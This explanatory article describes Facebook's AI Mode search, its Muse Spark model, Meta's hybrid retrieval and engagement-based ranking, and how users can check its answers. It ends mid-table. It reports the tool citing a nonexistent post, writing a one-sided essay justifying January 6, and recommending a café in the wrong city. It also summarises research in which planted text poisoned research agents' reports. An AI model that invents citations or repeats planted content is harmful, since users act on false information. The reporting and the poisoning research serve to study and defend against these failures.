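# Facebook's AI Mode search and AI photo and video tools, launched in June 2026

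## What Meta launched on 15 June 2026

On 15 June 2026 Meta added several generative AI features (software that writes text or makes pictures on request) to Facebook, its social network. The most prominent is AI Mode, a search tab that answers a user's question in writing, drawing on what other people have posted publicly. Ordinary Facebook search returns a list of results instead. The other additions are templates and effects for collages and video montages, and ready-made edits that change how a person in a photo is dressed or styled.

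New Facebook features have a very large potential audience. Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That figure does not measure use of AI Mode.

### The three parts and where to find them

Meta announced the release in a newsroom post, *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook*, describing AI Mode as a search tab with answers "rooted in the culture, opinions, and recommendations people share publicly". Jungco (2026) reported in *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, citing The Verge, that the tab appears beside existing search options such as People and Marketplace. Users can ask follow-up questions.

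The new templates and transitions are part of an older feature, camera roll suggestions, which picks photos and videos stored on a user's phone and suggests something to share. The June release added cutout collages, for example of outings with friends over the past month, and transition effects for video montages. Facebook shows users these suggestions without being asked, which may be why Meta doesn't say where to find them in the menus.

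Users can reach the photo presets in two ways. While making a story (a post that disappears after a day), they tap the AI Edit icon and select Wear It. For a profile picture, they tap "Restyle profile picture with AI" and select Wardrobe. The presets change clothing, hair and accessories. Meta gives the example of a sports fan virtually putting on a team jersey.

Meta uses the word "opt-in" only for the camera roll suggestions, which stay off until a user turns them on and can be turned off again at any time. They need a switch because they use photos that nobody has yet chosen to share. The presets have no equivalent switch, and they change a picture only when someone chooses it and taps the preset button. Meta does not call AI Mode opt-in, either for the people who search or for the people whose public posts supply the answers. The term is easy to misapply to the rest of the release, perhaps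 because the picture features are presented together. Scripps News' *Meta launches new AI search mode and photo editing tools on Facebook* (2026) grouped them as photo and video editing tools, and Meta's own post describes the presets a few lines after the opt-in sentence, under the same heading.

### Meta AI and Muse Spark

Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant, a chatbot like ChatGPT. It has its own app and website, and it also runs inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads and on Meta's camera glasses. It answers questions, generates images, interprets photographs and helps with shopping. Depending on the app, it may appear in a search bar, a group chat or the comments under a post. AI Mode is another way to use it, through a tab where Meta AI produces the answers.

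Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026, is the large language model behind the assistant. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer tunes by training the program on huge amounts of text. It can then respond to text it has never received before. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented Muse Spark as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a group that had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems. The model accepts images as well as text. Meta deliberately made it small and fast, and said larger models were in development. For a search tab in an app of Facebook's size, speed and cost per answer probably matter more than a top score on a difficult exam. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of strong models "at very low cost" when the company updated Muse Spark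 in July.

Meta's June announcement names Muse Spark as the model behind AI Mode. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) had already reported in April that Muse Spark would power the assistant. Some websites wrongly name Llama 3, probably because it ran Meta AI in 2024. The difference matters to anyone who wants to examine the system, because Meta let outsiders download Llama 3 and study it on their own machines but released Muse Spark as a closed model, keeping the design and code private.

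### Grounding and hallucination

Meta describes AI Mode's answers as "grounded" in what people say publicly. Grounding means basing a generated answer on material the system has looked up, instead of only on what the model learned in training. Suppose someone asks which swimming spots near Austin are quiet on weekday mornings. A model relying only on its training would write a plausible reply based on the text about Austin it had learned from, some of it years old. A grounded system first finds, say, a dozen posts from local Groups, then gives their text to the model with the question and has it write an answer from them. The answer can then reflect last week's post about a closed car park, which would not have been in training data from the year before.

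A hallucination is a statement or citation that a model produces without support in its sources. If none of those dozen posts mentions a lifeguard and the answer says there is one, the lifeguard is a hallucination. So is a quotation attributed to a Group member who never wrote it. Grounding makes hallucinations less likely, because the model has relevant text to work from, but it does not rule them out. It also does not protect against mistakes in the posts themselves. If a member wrote that entry is free when it costs five dollars, an answer that repeats "free" is false but grounded, so it is not a hallucination. This matters for a tool that relies on casual posts by strangers, because a reader who checks the answer against the post will find the same error there.

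### From the search bar of 2024 to AI Mode

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into Facebook's search bar in April 2024. By the end of July, it was available in 22 countries, six of them in Latin America, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Meta AI Expands to 22 Latin American Countries* (2024), whose headline wrongly places all 22 in the region. At that stage it was a general chatbot that people could open from the search bar.

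With its Muse Spark model, Meta began to draw on people's own posts for AI answers. Meta wrote in April 2026 that the model would over time allow features that cite recommendations and other content from Instagram, Facebook and Threads. It said answers would include Reels, photos and posts, "with credit back to the content creators". Some of this already worked in the Meta AI app, where users who looked up a place could see public posts from locals next to the conversation. On 12 May Meta began to bring Muse Spark to the assistant inside Facebook and its other apps, including their search bars.

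AI Mode therefore added a separate tab and a stated source of material to Facebook search, which already had the assistant and the model. The June announcement does not include the promise of credit, however. Meta does not explain in it whether answers link to the posts behind them, and users need those links to check the answers.

In May, Meta tried a narrower version of the idea with Forum, a standalone app that presents Facebook Groups in the style of the discussion site Reddit. Users can ask a question in Forum's "Ask" tab and get an answer drawn from Group discussions. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* treats AI Mode as the same logic applied in the main app to a far larger pool of public content. That seems a fair description of what the user sees. Meta's AI Mode announcement does not mention Forum, so it is unclear whether the two products share any underlying technology.

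Both followed several smaller AI additions to Facebook. The Next Web lists animated profile pictures in February, automatic replies for Marketplace sellers in March, and an assistant for content creators on 3 June.

### Why Meta might want it

Meta's stated reasons for the launch are that AI Mode offers "real perspectives and experiences" in place of a generic list, and that the release as a whole helps people get more done with less effort. The company also has a larger ambition to build what it calls personal superintelligence, an assistant that understands a person's world by drawing on their relationships and context. Zuckerberg used the phrase again in October, when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results.

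The commercial explanations come from reporters. *Meta’s new ‘AI Mode’ on Facebook pulls from public info* (2026), a TechCrunch story reproduced by Ammon News, describes the launch as part of Meta's attempt to catch up in AI and get people to use its chatbot more. This is plausible, but the effect on Facebook as a whole is less clear. Ordinary Facebook search already leads mostly to other parts of Facebook, so an answer in the tab keeps few people from leaving. Meta would gain mainly from questions that people now take to Google or a rival chatbot. It could also lose visits to Groups, because people who have read a summary of a Group discussion have less reason to open the Group.

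Google offers a precedent for that loss. Google's AI Mode, a separate product, began as an experiment in the United States in 2025 and started to reach people outside the company's testing programme at its developer conference that year, according to Google (2025). The Next Web connects Google's changes to search with a collapse in publishers' traffic and reports that roughly 60% of queries now end without a click. It says Meta is applying the same approach to social posts, with the advantage of decades of public content that no competitor can match. The outlet infers that Meta is competing with Google. Meta's June announcement does not name Google, and comes closest when it says its answers are "not just links".

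The paid tiers are real products, but their connection with AI Mode is again a reporter's interpretation. Meta AI was free in April, when Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the company was considering paid versions. On 27 May Meta launched Facebook Plus and Instagram Plus at $3.99 a month each, with ad-free browsing and premium features. The Next Web also reports that Meta announced two AI subscriptions for later in the year, Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99, with access to more advanced models and higher usage limits. Meta One Premium costs almost the same as ChatGPT Plus and Google's Gemini Advanced. In the reporter's interpretation, Meta is betting that people will adopt AI more readily inside apps they open every day than in a separate tool.

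Meta's announcement mentions no price or subscription for AI Mode, and nothing in it suggests that subscribers get better answers, although the company has large costs to cover. Quartz put Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at between $115 billion and $135 billion, mostly for infrastructure. Total expenses in the third quarter were 68% higher than a year before, by Veiga's account, or about 36% higher without a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement.

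### Where the coverage disagrees

Meta names no country, language or minimum age for AI Mode. The best available information is The Next Web's report that it is rolling out to users in the United States. This fits Meta's recent practice. The new Meta AI features of April also started in the United States, and the creator assistant of 3 June went to the United States, India and Canada. Meta also used the phrase "rolling out", which normally means that accounts get a feature gradually. Jungco wrote a day after the announcement that users would have the new search "soon".

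The accounts also differ on which posts AI Mode can use. Meta mentions Groups and Reels, while The Next Web adds Marketplace listings and describes product recommendations from them. Both accounts can be true, since Meta's wording ("like") presents Groups and Reels as examples. Meta AI could already search Marketplace through a shopping mode that shows nearby listings on a map, which Meta described in the May update to its Muse Spark post, but that does not confirm The Next Web's report that AI Mode uses these listings.

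Sources differ on whether AI Mode uses public posts from apps other than Facebook. The Next Web and TechCrunch both write of public posts across "the platform", which suggests Facebook alone. Meta's phrase is "across our apps", which Jungco takes to include other Meta services. Meta's own wording deserves more weight, so AI Mode may also use public posts from Instagram or Threads, though Meta has not listed the apps.

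### What had changed by late 2026

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have withdrawn AI Mode or announced it for any more countries. Users can check whether they have it by running a search in the Facebook app and looking for the tab.

The model is harder to identify because Meta has kept releasing new ones. On 9 July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced a version that was better at coding, computer use and handling images. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announced a more capable series on 12 October, used version 1.3 as a point of comparison. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model whose 816 billion parameters outsiders can download, a partial reversal of Meta's closed policy in April. On 9 November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) added Muse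 Ember, a cheap model for repetitive work such as extracting facts from long documents.

Any of these models could power a search tab, but Meta does not appear to have said which one does. The uses it named for Muse Wonder were its developer tools and, soon afterwards, a personal agent, with subscribers getting access first. AI Mode launched on Muse Spark and probably now runs on a later version of it, since companies usually move their assistants to newer models. A June test of AI Mode may therefore describe a system that has since changed.

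The personal agent is likely to cause confusion because it is simply called Muse. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) appeared on 8 September, although the Associated Press dates the launch to August. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a free app and a chatbot inside Meta's feeds that answer conversational questions and help with purchases. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October, according to Veiga. Those accounts are for the agent, so they don't show how many people search with AI Mode.

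## Asking a question, and how Facebook finds matching posts

A user opens Facebook search, enters a question and picks AI Mode from the search options. The question can be an ordinary sentence, according to the TechCrunch story that Ammon News carried.

Users can then ask a follow-up. Someone who has asked about quiet swimming spots near Austin might add "do any of them have shade?" That question doesn't work as a search on its own because it doesn't mention swimming or Austin. A system can either rewrite it as a full question and search again, or answer from the posts it has already found. The second method can't use a post about shade that the first search missed. Meta has not disclosed which method AI Mode uses, so a user who wants a new search is better off typing the whole question again.

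Before the model can write an answer, Facebook has to find posts that match the question. This step, called retrieval, only looks up stored posts and leaves the model unchanged. The subheading of Bonifield's *Facebook’s new AI Mode search gets its info from public posts* (2026), a launch story for The Verge, makes retrieval easy to confuse with training because it refers to answers based on what Muse Spark has "learned" from the social network.

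In 2013, Facebook's *Under the hood building posts search* reported that the index held more than one trillion posts, with a billion new posts every day. No language model can process all of that for each question, so it receives only the few posts that the retrieval system selects. If retrieval misses the best post, using a better model will not help.

### The closest system that Meta has described

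Meta has not published how AI Mode retrieves posts, but it has described a closely related system, the search for Facebook Groups, which it recently rebuilt. *Modernizing Facebook Scoped Search* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) describes the design. Meta explained it more plainly in an engineering post in April 2026, two months before AI Mode launched.

Meta has not confirmed that AI Mode uses this system, but there are reasons to suspect a connection. AI Mode draws on Groups, and according to the April post, the new system already powers a "discussions module" on Facebook Search. The post also describes an "effort tax" on people who must read dozens of comments about snake plants to piece together a watering schedule, and a written answer removes that work. But Su and colleagues describe searches inside a single group, while AI Mode has to search many groups as well as Reels, and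 neither document mentions AI Mode. The Groups system is good evidence of how Meta builds this kind of search, though AI Mode could differ from it at any step.

The system first splits the query's text into units, puts them into a standard form and, where that helps, rewrites the query or breaks it into parts. Su and colleagues give no examples of rewriting, but a question such as "how often should I water a snake plant and does it need sun" could plausibly become two searches. The system then looks for posts with the same words and, at the same time, for posts with a similar meaning. It merges the two sets of posts and ranks them. Engineers call this combination hybrid retrieval.

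### Matching words with Unicorn

The word-matching path uses Unicorn, a search engine that Facebook began to build in 2009. Unicorn is an inverted index, which, like the index at the back of a book, lists the items that contain each term. Sankar, Lassen and Curtiss explain these lists in *Under the hood building out the infrastructure for graph search* with a small index of five user accounts. The list for "david" contains accounts 1001 and 10003, and the list for "johnson" contains 1001, 5542 and 10003. A search for both words returns the accounts on both lists, 1001 and 10003. The method is fast because Unicorn never has to look at the other accounts.

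*Unicorn* (Curtiss, Becker and colleagues, 2013) reported that the system answered billions of queries a day, typically within a few hundred milliseconds, by keeping the whole index in memory. Sankar and colleagues wrote that a live feed of changes kept the index current to within seconds.

Unicorn can also sort each list by a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the query, and stop after a set number of matches. When a common word matches millions of items, the less important ones may never reach the ranking stage, even if they would have answered the question well. Sankar and colleagues do not explain how Facebook measured importance.

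Word matching works well for names and exact phrases but fails when the person asking and the person posting choose different words. Su and colleagues give the example of someone who searches a group for "small individual cakes with frosting" when its members write "cupcakes". According to Meta's engineering post, a traditional keyword system might return nothing.

### Matching meanings with embeddings

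The other path compares meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Meta makes embeddings with a neural network called the search semantic retriever, which has 12 layers and 200 million parameters. A chatbot's language model has billions of parameters, but this network has to be small because it runs while the user waits. Su and colleagues put the extra delay from this kind of search at a few milliseconds.

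The network has one part for queries and another for posts. Meta runs the part for posts in advance and stores the resulting embeddings, so at search time it only has to compute the query's embedding and find the stored embeddings closest to it.

"Closest" needs a definition. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search*, describe the earlier Facebook system on which Su and colleagues built, and they use cosine similarity:

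similarity(Q, D) = (Q · D) / (‖Q‖ × ‖D‖)

Q is the embedding of the query and D is the embedding of the document, here a post. Q · D is the sum of the products from multiplying the first number of Q by the first number of D, the second by the second, and so on. ‖Q‖ is the length of Q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖D‖ is the same for D. Dividing Q · D by ‖Q‖‖D‖ gives the cosine of the angle between Q and D when each is drawn as an arrow. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

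Real embeddings are long (Huang and colleagues tested some with 128 numbers), but invented ones with two numbers are enough to show how the cupcake search works. Suppose the network produces these:

| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Query: "small individual cakes with frosting" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Post: "Chocolate cupcakes for Saturday's bake sale" | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Post: "Small individual soap cakes with lavender frosting" | (0.96, −0.28) |

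All three have a length of 1 (for the query, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the top matters.

Cupcake post: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

Soap post: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60

The cupcake post ranks first by a wide margin, although it shares no words with the query. A pure keyword search would rank the soap post first, because it contains all five of the query's words, and would not return the cupcake post.

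A similarity score has no natural cut-off for what counts as a match, so engineers have to choose one. In an example from people search, Huang and colleagues accept anything within a distance of 0.24, where distance is 1 minus similarity. That cut-off would include the cupcake post, at 0.04, and exclude the soap post, at 0.40. Meta has not published the cut-off for group posts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to interpret, giving the example of a post about cappuccino that scores 0.89 for "Italian coffee drink". Unlike a keyword match, where anyone can see which words agreed, the score doesn't show why the post matched.

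### How the network learns what is similar

Facebook trained its 2020 network on groups of three: a query, a result that somebody had clicked after typing it, and a result picked at random. The training penalizes the network unless the clicked result is closer to the query than the random one by some margin m:

penalty = max(0, distance to clicked result − distance to random result + m)

If people had clicked the cupcake post in the earlier example, and the margin were 0.2, the sum would be 0.04 − 0.40 + 0.2 = −0.16, so the penalty would be 0 and the network wouldn't change. If the distances were reversed, the penalty would be 0.56, and training would adjust the parameters to reduce it.

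So a query and a result count as "similar in meaning" partly because people who typed the query clicked on the result. The choice of comparison also matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the random results with ones that users had seen but not clicked, the people-search model's recall (the share of the right results that it found) fell by 55 percentage points. They think this happened because results people have seen are nearly all close misses, while most of what a search engine must reject is unrelated to the query. Meta has not described how it trained the newer network for Groups.

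The 2020 network also used facts about the searcher. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone in Louisville, Kentucky, searching for groups with the query "equipment for sale". A text-only version returned groups such as "EQUIPMENT FOR SALE WORLDWIDE" and one for musical equipment. With location added, all seven top groups concerned farm equipment, and nearly all of them named Kentucky. Adding such context to the text improved recall for group search by 16%. If AI Mode does something similar, two people who type the same question could get answers drawn from different posts. That would be welcome for a question about swimming spots "near me", but harder to notice and perhaps less welcome for one about a medicine.

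### What a fast search can miss

Comparing a query with every stored embedding gives exact results but takes too long for large collections. Meta uses Faiss, a software library its researchers wrote and released as open source in 2017. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) explains that users accept imperfect results in return for faster searches and lower memory use. Faiss only finds neighbours among embeddings that another program has produced, and does not interpret them.

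In the 2020 system, Facebook compressed embeddings, sorted them into clusters in advance, and searched only the clusters nearest to the query. Huang and colleagues tested how often the single best match, according to an exact search, appeared among the first ten results of this faster search. When the fast search covered 0.58% of the index, the best match appeared 74.81% of the time without compression and 74.27% of the time with each embedding compressed to 32 bytes. At 16 bytes the figure fell to 67.54%, though a better compression method recovered most of the loss. Compression can therefore have very little effect on accuracy. Skipping more than 99% of the index has a larger effect, since the best match was missing from the top ten in about a quarter of these tests. That may not matter when ten good posts contain the same information, but it could spoil the answer when only one member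 has posted the correct bus timetable.

Those settings are six years old, and Meta has surely changed them. LinkedIn instead uses exhaustive search on graphics processors to find jobs and people, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026). Facebook's collection of posts is probably far larger, which would explain why Meta still uses approximate search.

In 2020 Facebook also deliberately shrank its embedding index by including only popular pages and groups, recent events and users who had been active in the past month. It skipped the embedding search for some queries, such as those from people looking for something they had found before. If Meta still selects this way, a search by meaning could miss a quiet group with excellent advice that a keyword search would find.

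Timing could have a similar effect. Unicorn takes in changes within seconds, whereas Su and colleagues write that Meta generates the embeddings of group posts offline, but don't report how often. A post from this morning about a closed car park might therefore appear in a search for "car park" before it appears in a search that asks where to leave a vehicle.

### Ranking by expected clicks, shares and comments

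After retrieval, the system merges the posts from both paths and ranks them. The word-matching scores, TF-IDF and BM25, increase more when a post contains a rare query word such as "frosting" than a common one such as "with". The meaning score is the cosine similarity. A ranking model uses whatever scores each post has to predict how people will respond to it.

Su and colleagues name three responses that count, each with its own weight: clicks, shares and comments. They describe the model that predicts all three together as "anticipated". By April 2026, Meta wrote that it had moved to this design so that results would be both relevant and likely to produce "meaningful community interaction". Meta has not published the weights.

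An invented case shows what such weights can do. A group member searches for "is the outdoor pool open on Mondays". One post reads "Closed Mondays, open 7 to 7 the rest of the week", which is correct. Another reads "On Mondays it's open to anyone who can climb a fence". Suppose a click counts once, a comment twice and a share three times, and that the model predicts these probabilities:

| Post | Click | Comment | Share | Score |
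|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.37 |
| Joke | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.67 |

The joke ranks first by a wide margin. The plain answer would have ranked first on clicks alone, though even clicks understate its value, because a person who can read "closed Mondays" in the results has no reason to click. Both posts are about the pool on Mondays, so neither the word scores nor the meaning score would differ much between them.

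This does little harm in an ordinary list of results, because people can see the joke and read the next post. A written answer is riskier because the user may never see the list. If AI Mode ranks posts this way and passes only the top few to the model, a dull but correct post could be dropped before it reaches the model. The model might also recognize the joke and ignore it. Meta has not published enough detail to tell which of these happens.

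Facebook's main search also ranks results by expected engagement. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system*, a public explanation last updated on 1 April 2026, describes how the system gathers eligible results, scores them, applies integrity measures and puts them in order. For posts, the system predicts how likely the user is to comment, click or like. Meta lists some of the significant signals: the number of likes, the post's age and language, the rate at which people click on it, and whether the user seems to want news. None of the listed signals measures whether a post is correct. Results also depend on the user's past activity, though users can search without that personalization from the Feeds tab. Meta's page does not cover AI Mode, so it is unclear whether this option works there.

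The preference for engagement predates AI Mode. In Facebook's *Under the hood indexing and ranking in graph search*, engineers wrote that their goal was to maximize "searcher happiness", which they measured partly by how often people clicked and engaged. That measure is sensible for finding a friend's profile, since people click on the right friend. It works less well for questions of fact, because searchers often can't tell whether an answer is right when they click on it.

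A language model that reads each post during ranking could in principle tell a joke from an answer. In April 2026, Meta still listed using a language model this way as a plan. LinkedIn already uses language models to rank its job and people results at hundreds of thousands of queries per second, so speed doesn't necessarily rule this out. But if Meta trained the model to predict clicks, shares and comments, it might still rank the swimming-pool joke highly because people enjoy jokes.

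### How much the new Groups search improved results

Su and colleagues tested the rebuilt search by replaying queries in groups and having Llama 3, an earlier Meta language model, judge whether each result was relevant. They compared the old system with three alternatives: the old retrieval with a new ranking model, the old ranking with embedding retrieval added, and both changes together. The table gives their results for the first five and first ten posts as percentages.

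| Measure | Old system | New ranking only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, top 5 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Relevant or somewhat relevant, top 5 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| Judge errors, top 5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Relevant, top 10 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Relevant or somewhat relevant, top 10 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Judge errors, top 10 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

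Together, the two changes raised the share of relevant posts in the top five by only half a percentage point, or about one extra relevant post in every 40 searches. Embedding retrieval without the new ranking model did slightly better, at 85.5%, but the full system did better over the top ten.

Su and colleagues report no sample sizes or tests of statistical significance, so the differences could be partly noise. If the judgements were independent, each version would need about 39,000 of them to distinguish a half-point gap at this level clearly from chance. Replaying the same queries through both versions would reduce that number. Meta is large enough to run such a test easily, and Su and colleagues call theirs large-scale, but readers can't check whether it was large enough.

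The top-ten figures are also odd. If 84.7% of the old system's first five posts were relevant and 90.0% of its first ten, then about 95% of posts six to ten must have been relevant, yet a ranking system should put its best results first. The most likely explanation is that the two rows cover different queries or count results differently. Su and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

Embeddings may be more useful than the small gains suggest, because the relevant rate is a share of only the posts that the search returned. A keyword search that finds nothing for "small individual cakes with frosting" returns no posts to mark as irrelevant, so it may not lower the old system's score. Most queries probably share some words with the posts they are looking for, and the old system already handled those well. A better test of the cupcake problem would count the searches that used to fail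 and now succeed, but Su and colleagues do not report that number.

In the paper, "error rate" means the share of cases in which Llama 3 failed to give a valid judgement, such as when it misunderstood the instructions or produced output in the wrong format. It does not count wrong search results. Meta appears to be using this measure when it promises better relevance with "no increase in error rates" in its April post, which would show only that Llama 3 failed no more often than before. It failed in more than 10% of cases for the top five results and about 15% for the top ten, rates many times larger than the improvements. If it tends to fail on difficult posts, the missing judgements could easily shift the results by more than half a percentage point. A separate "skip rate", for results that the testing software could not process at all, stayed at around 1% to 2%.

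Llama 3 is instructed to count a post as "somewhat relevant" if it shares a general theme with the query, even if the two are about different sports. A post about a football match would therefore be somewhat relevant to a question about tennis courts. This generous standard suits someone browsing a group, but it is too loose for choosing the evidence behind a factual answer.

Su and colleagues argue that a language model's judgements are more consistent and less biased than people's. The model is also faster and cheaper. However, they do not compare Llama 3's judgements with those of human raters, so its agreement with people is unknown. In 2020, Huang and colleagues warned that embedding search may return more irrelevant results than word matching, so they had human raters label its results and used the labels to train a filter.

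Su and colleagues write in their summary that online measurements showed significantly more engagement among real users, and Meta's April post reports an improvement over the old system in the number of people who search each day. Neither source gives figures for these claims.

None of these tests measured whether the posts were true. A good judge of relevance should mark a post as relevant to the question even if it wrongly says that the pool opens on Mondays. The Next Web similarly points out that Meta has not publicly described any way for AI Mode to distinguish a dermatologist's post from a conspiracy theorist's. The published design of the Groups search doesn't describe one either.

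### From posts to an answer

Meta has disclosed least about the last step, in which Muse Spark turns posts into an answer. It says only that answers are "grounded" in what people say publicly. It does not say how many posts the model receives, whether it receives whole posts or extracts, or whether their order matters.

In many group discussions, the question is in the post and the answers are in the comments. Someone writes "Why are my snake plant's leaves going yellow?" and 30 people reply. The post is an excellent match for another person with the same problem, but it contains no advice. A model that receives it without the comments has only the question to work from. Su and colleagues describe embeddings of group posts but do not mention comments. Meta's engineers clearly know about the problem, since their example of the effort tax is a person reading through comments, but they do not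 explain how any system passes comments to a language model.

Reels raise a similar difficulty. The advice in a short video can be in the caption, the speech or the footage. A system that indexed only captions would miss a swimmer who points at the rocks and warns people not to dive there. Muse Spark can process images, but Meta has not disclosed whether AI Mode gives it any frames from the video.

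The model also has to handle conflicting advice. If one member waters a snake plant every two weeks and another once a month, the model could report both views, choose the more popular one, or blend them into "every two to four weeks", which neither member recommended. Readers can decide for themselves when they see a list of search results, but AI Mode decides for them, using rules that Meta has not published.

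When retrieval finds nothing useful, AI Mode could tell the user so, or Muse Spark could answer from what it learned in training. Meta has not disclosed which it does, and an answer from training might look the same on screen as one drawn from a neighbour's post.

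## Checking an answer before relying on it

Meta does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for AI Mode, so the best evidence about its answers comes from Allison Johnson, a senior reviewer at the technology site The Verge, who tried the tab in June 2026, soon after the launch. In *AI search grounded in Facebook posts?* (Johnson, 2026), she reported good suggestions and plain mistakes, sometimes in the same answer.

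The article also reports that AI Mode can cite the posts behind an answer, so users can check them, and that its sources include Instagram Reels as well as Facebook Groups. Meta's announcement was vague on both points.

### What The Verge found

Johnson tried to get AI Mode to repeat well-known falsehoods and mostly failed. AI Mode did not claim that vaccines cause autism, spread conspiracy theories about 9/11 or call American elections rigged. It did worse on whether the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were "patriots". The reply opened with "Here is the essay you requested" and then gave a dubious theoretical justification of the riot. When Johnson pressed further, AI Mode declined to help.

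The practical questions were closer to what Meta built the tool for. "Summer escapes near me", a prompt from Meta's launch material, produced sound but obvious ideas for someone near Seattle: Whidbey Island, Mount Rainier and hikes in the Cascades. Some came from influencer-style posts. One of these posts included an AI-generated map of Puget Sound that showed the town of Snohomish in two places far apart.

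AI Mode did worse with more specific requests. When asked for things to do nearby, it recommended swimming at the community pool but warned that the pool would be closed that weekend. It cited the opening hours and a post on the pool's Facebook page. Johnson found nothing on the page about a weekend closure, and the cited post did not seem to exist. According to the pool's website, it was open on Saturday.

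For a family trip to downtown Minneapolis, AI Mode found an indoor mini golf course that Johnson had missed in earlier research. It also recommended a coffee shop with a children's play area, but the shop was in Austin, Texas. A second run of the same query dropped the coffee shop, kept some of the other places and added a barbecue restaurant with a large play area. The restaurant was slightly outside the requested neighbourhood but otherwise ideal, and Johnson thought the tool might have just planned the family's holiday.

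A few queries can prove that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is. The article describes four practical answers, two of which contained a factual error about a recommended place. Even if those four were a random sample of answers to everyone's questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share with such an error would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample also wasn't random, because a reviewer picks questions that are likely to be revealing and reports the memorable results.

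The good result on misinformation is also uncertain, because a tool that passes on three topics could, by a similar calculation, fail on as many as 63% of such topics. Johnson doesn't give the exact wording of those prompts or the number of attempts, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly.

### What causes wrong answers, and how to catch them

Sometimes the source post is false, like the map with two Snohomishes. Opening the post won't reveal the mistake, so the user has to check the fact against a source that doesn't rely on the post, in this case an ordinary map.

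The comments under a post can also help, though an AI answer may leave out the useful ones. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions much as AI Mode does from Facebook posts. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments Reddit Answers used with those it passed over. Of the comments it used, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. The median comment it used arrived 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. A correction usually arrives later, as a reply to the comment it corrects. If AI Mode selects comments in a similar way, someone who opens the discussion and scrolls down may find a correction, such as "that closed last year", under the tip that the answer repeated.

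A post that was true when someone wrote it can go out of date. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Google's AI search features and found that they sometimes sent people to an eating disorders helpline that had been out of service since 2023. The date on the source is the first thing to check, but a recent date doesn't prove that the information is current, because people often repeat old information. For anything that changes, such as a phone number or a price, the organization's own current page is a better source.

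In other cases the post is correct and the model misreads it. Common Sense Media asked Google which artist was at number one on the Billboard Artist 100, a chart of musicians. One feature named the artist with the number one song, which is ranked on a different chart. To catch this kind of error, the user has to find the exact sentence that is supposed to support the claim and read it with its conditions. Someone skimming could easily confuse "closed this weekend for a swim meet" with "closed at weekends".

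An invented citation is easier to spot, because its link leads nowhere or to a page without the cited post. A link to a post that its author has deleted would look the same, but the user can treat both cases alike because neither link supports the claim.

The post about the Austin coffee shop was true and current but still useless, because a café where children can play fits the Minneapolis question in every respect except the city. Meta has not explained this error, but a search by meaning could easily rank the café highly if it gave too little weight to location. Users can catch such errors by looking up the full address on a map before making plans. Including the city and state in the question may also help, particularly for a town with a common name.

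People can also write posts hoping that an AI system will pick them up. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on programs that run many web searches and write a report from the results. They altered search results inside their own test system and planted nothing on the live web. Adding as few as 13 words to one page got a chosen name into 38% to 51% of the reports for which the search returned the altered text. In one example, the program called a nonexistent Austin restaurant "highly recommended".

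Zhang and colleagues did not test AI Mode, but they name Facebook among the sites where such text could work, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A map search would expose an imaginary restaurant, but a real one that pays for praise is much harder to catch. The user can check whether the recommending account ever posts about anything else and look for people who recommend the place independently, though neither check is reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that simple automated detection wasn't reliable either. Removing all user-written pages stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse, and AI Mode couldn't use that remedy because it would have no posts left.

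The January 6 essay's weakness was its one-sided argument, which none of these causes explains. The essay may not have contained any false dates or numbers. For questions like this, it is more useful to ask for the strongest case on the other side, or to rephrase the question without a loaded word such as "patriots" and see how much the answer changes.

### Working through the pool example

The pool answer contained one claim that a family might act on, that the pool would be closed over the weekend. The table shows each check applied to that claim.

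| Check | Result | What follows |
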